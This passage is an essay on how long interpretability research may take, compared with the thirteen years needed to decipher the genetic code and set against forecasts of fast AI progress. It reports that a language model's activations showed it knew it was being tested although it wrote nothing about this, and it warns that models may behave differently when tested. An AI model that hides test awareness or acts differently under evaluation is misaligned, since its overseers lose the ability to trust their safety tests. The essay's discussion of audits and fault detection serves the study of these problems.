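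Selection is also a problem within interpretability. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* acknowledged in 2023 that most mechanistic work had used small or toy models, while the leading models were growing much faster. A network that does modular addition is good for testing methods, but success there is weak evidence of how long it would take to decipher a large language model. Lindsey and colleagues' success rate of about a quarter of prompts is more useful for forecasting, because it includes the failures.

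### What could play the part of the codon table

Biochemists could count how many of the 64 codons they had left to decipher. Researchers have suggested several goals for interpretability, but it is harder to tell when those goals have been met.

The most obvious equivalent is a complete list of features. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. By that estimate, the list would be about 3% complete. But the billion is a guess, and the number of features researchers find depends on the size of the dictionary they train. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* still lists the formal definition of a feature among its open questions. A complete list would not be enough either, since Amodei asks "So what?" even about knowing all the concepts and circuits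 in a model.

Another possible criterion is prediction. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) had AI agents describe individual neurons and tested how well the descriptions predicted when the neurons would fire. It concluded that neurons are sparse, predictable and can be described concisely, contrary to the usual view that they have too many meanings to study directly. A test like this could become a completion criterion if researchers decided in advance how accurate the predictions must be, for what share of the neurons and on which texts. But good descriptions of every neuron might still not tell researchers what the whole network will do, just as a list of a cell's proteins does not explain how the cell works.

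Predicting only the network's outputs would be too weak a test, because an exact copy of the network would pass without explaining anything. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) proposes a stricter standard called explanatory faithfulness, which requires an explanation to give the network's intermediate steps as well as its answers. The values the explanation implies at successive layers (s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on) should closely match the network's real activations (x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on) on the kinds of input in question.

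This standard would reject an explanation that gets the right answers by a different route, but it has two weaknesses as a test of whether the work is finished. Someone still has to decide how close the match must be. An exact copy of the network would also match at every layer, so the explanation must also be much simpler than the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that such a simple explanation may not always be possible. They describe the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, their name for the belief that people can understand the algorithms networks learn, as a conjecture that interpretability needs in order to succeed.

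The third option is to give up on explaining the whole network and test whether researchers can detect one dangerous property, such as a tendency to deceive. In his essay, Amodei set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a fault and other teams tried to find it. Several teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

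*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool for this kind of work. The method trains two copies of a language model, one to turn an activation into a short text and the other to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the text has to preserve information. The researchers used the method to look for problems in Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released it, and found cases where the model's activations indicated that it was in a test, although it had written nothing about this. They confirmed these findings with other methods, because training does not directly reward texts for being true.

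This criterion is the easiest to apply, because researchers can score detection methods on faults they planted themselves. But they can't tell from planted faults how many natural ones a method would miss. A method that misses 14% of planted faults would still find all of a set of 20 about one time in twenty, since 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05. The score also applies only to faults like the planted ones, and nobody knows how closely a model's natural faults would resemble them.

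Detection can still reveal things that a model's answers don't show. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about hacking. Judging by the neurons, most of the training methods had hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. Neurons were less impressive at recognising harmful text. They generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples.

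Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards goals of this kind. For years it mainly tried to understand networks completely, which would have meant finding something like the codon table. Lindsey (2026) announced in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that the newest models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading it. Another is that Anthropic needs to investigate cases where its models have misbehaved. These reasons make other work more urgent for now, but they do not imply that full understanding is impossible.

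### Whether the logic alone would be enough for safety

Interpretability researchers may reach something like the 1961 model of the lac operon long before they can explain a network in detail. That model had the right logic but lacked many parts. Whether similar knowledge of a network would make it safe depends on what someone wants to do with it.

Partial understanding may be enough to find and correct a particular fault. With the 1961 model, a geneticist could choose mutations that would leave the lac genes permanently on or off, although nobody knew what the repressor was made of. Similarly, researchers changed a language model's answer by swapping Texas features for California features, although nobody understood the rest of the model. Amodei argues that interpretability is not "an all-or-nothing matter", because each advance helps people find more problems.

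It would not be enough to guarantee that a fault is absent. Someone who relied on the 1961 diagram alone would have wrongly expected bacteria given an ordinary mixture of lactose and glucose to make plenty of β-galactosidase. The operon's extra operators and the backup components in networks are reasons for similar caution. A safety team might disable the circuit behind a dangerous behaviour, see the behaviour disappear in tests, and not know about a second circuit that can produce it.

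Another difficulty is that a language model, unlike *E. coli*, may recognise when it is being tested and behave differently. Gaps in an explanation of the model therefore matter more, because ordinary tests may not reveal what the explanation leaves out. So partial knowledge of the mechanism is most useful for showing people where to look, alongside other tests and limits on what the model can do.

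### Thirteen years and the forecasts for AI

How long interpretability takes matters partly because AI is changing so fast. In November 2026, the evaluation group METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on unusually close access to the company. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

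Lifland and colleagues belong to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario. They calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, the chance of this happening by November had been less than 4%. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

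Comparing these dates with the biological cases requires choosing a start date for interpretability research. Amodei writes that early mechanistic work on image-recognition networks began in 2014 and Anthropic's work on language models in 2021.

| Starting point | 13 years later, as for the code | 21 years later, as for the logic of the lac operon |
|---|---|---|
| 2014, image-recognition networks | 2027 | 2035 |
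| 2021, language models | 2034 | 2042 |
| 2026, today's models | 2039 | 2047 |

Only the earliest starting point, 2014, combined with the faster case, gives a date as early as 2027. That starting point is the least suitable, because the large language models that people now want to understand did not exist then. Amodei's range of 2030 to 2035 also falls after the date when Lifland and colleagues expect superhuman AI researchers.

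AI may also speed up interpretability. AI systems already run some of the experiments, including investigations of deliberately misaligned models with the tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed. If they made the work 1.7 times as fast, thirteen years of research would take 13/1.7 ≈ 7.6 years. Finishing it in one year would require a thirteenfold speedup. Superhuman AI researchers might achieve that, but people would then be relying on AI to explain AI before they knew whether they could trust it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* argues that people will need a theory they can understand unless they are willing to let AI systems police themselves.

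Faster progress in AI also changes what researchers have to explain. *E. coli* was essentially the same organism in 1966 as in 1953, so biologists could build on old results. AI companies keep replacing their models, and nobody knows how much of what researchers learn about one model will apply to the next.

The AI forecasts are uncertain too. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The AI Futures Project has often changed its estimates. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures was at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.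 By November the group thought AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

Crick was too optimistic when he thought in 1961 that the code might be solved within a year. Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly erred in the other direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that forecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected slower progress. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but their predictions for the next six months would have been fairly accurate as predictions for the next six to 18 months.

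Even if the forecast of 2027 is wrong by several years, powerful AI could arrive before anyone has the equivalent of a codon table for it. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or slow development, which would give interpretability researchers more time. Amodei hoped export controls on chips would give democratic countries a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it for interpretability. That might be enough to improve a method for detecting faults, but it is much less than the thirteen years biologists needed for a table of 64 entries.
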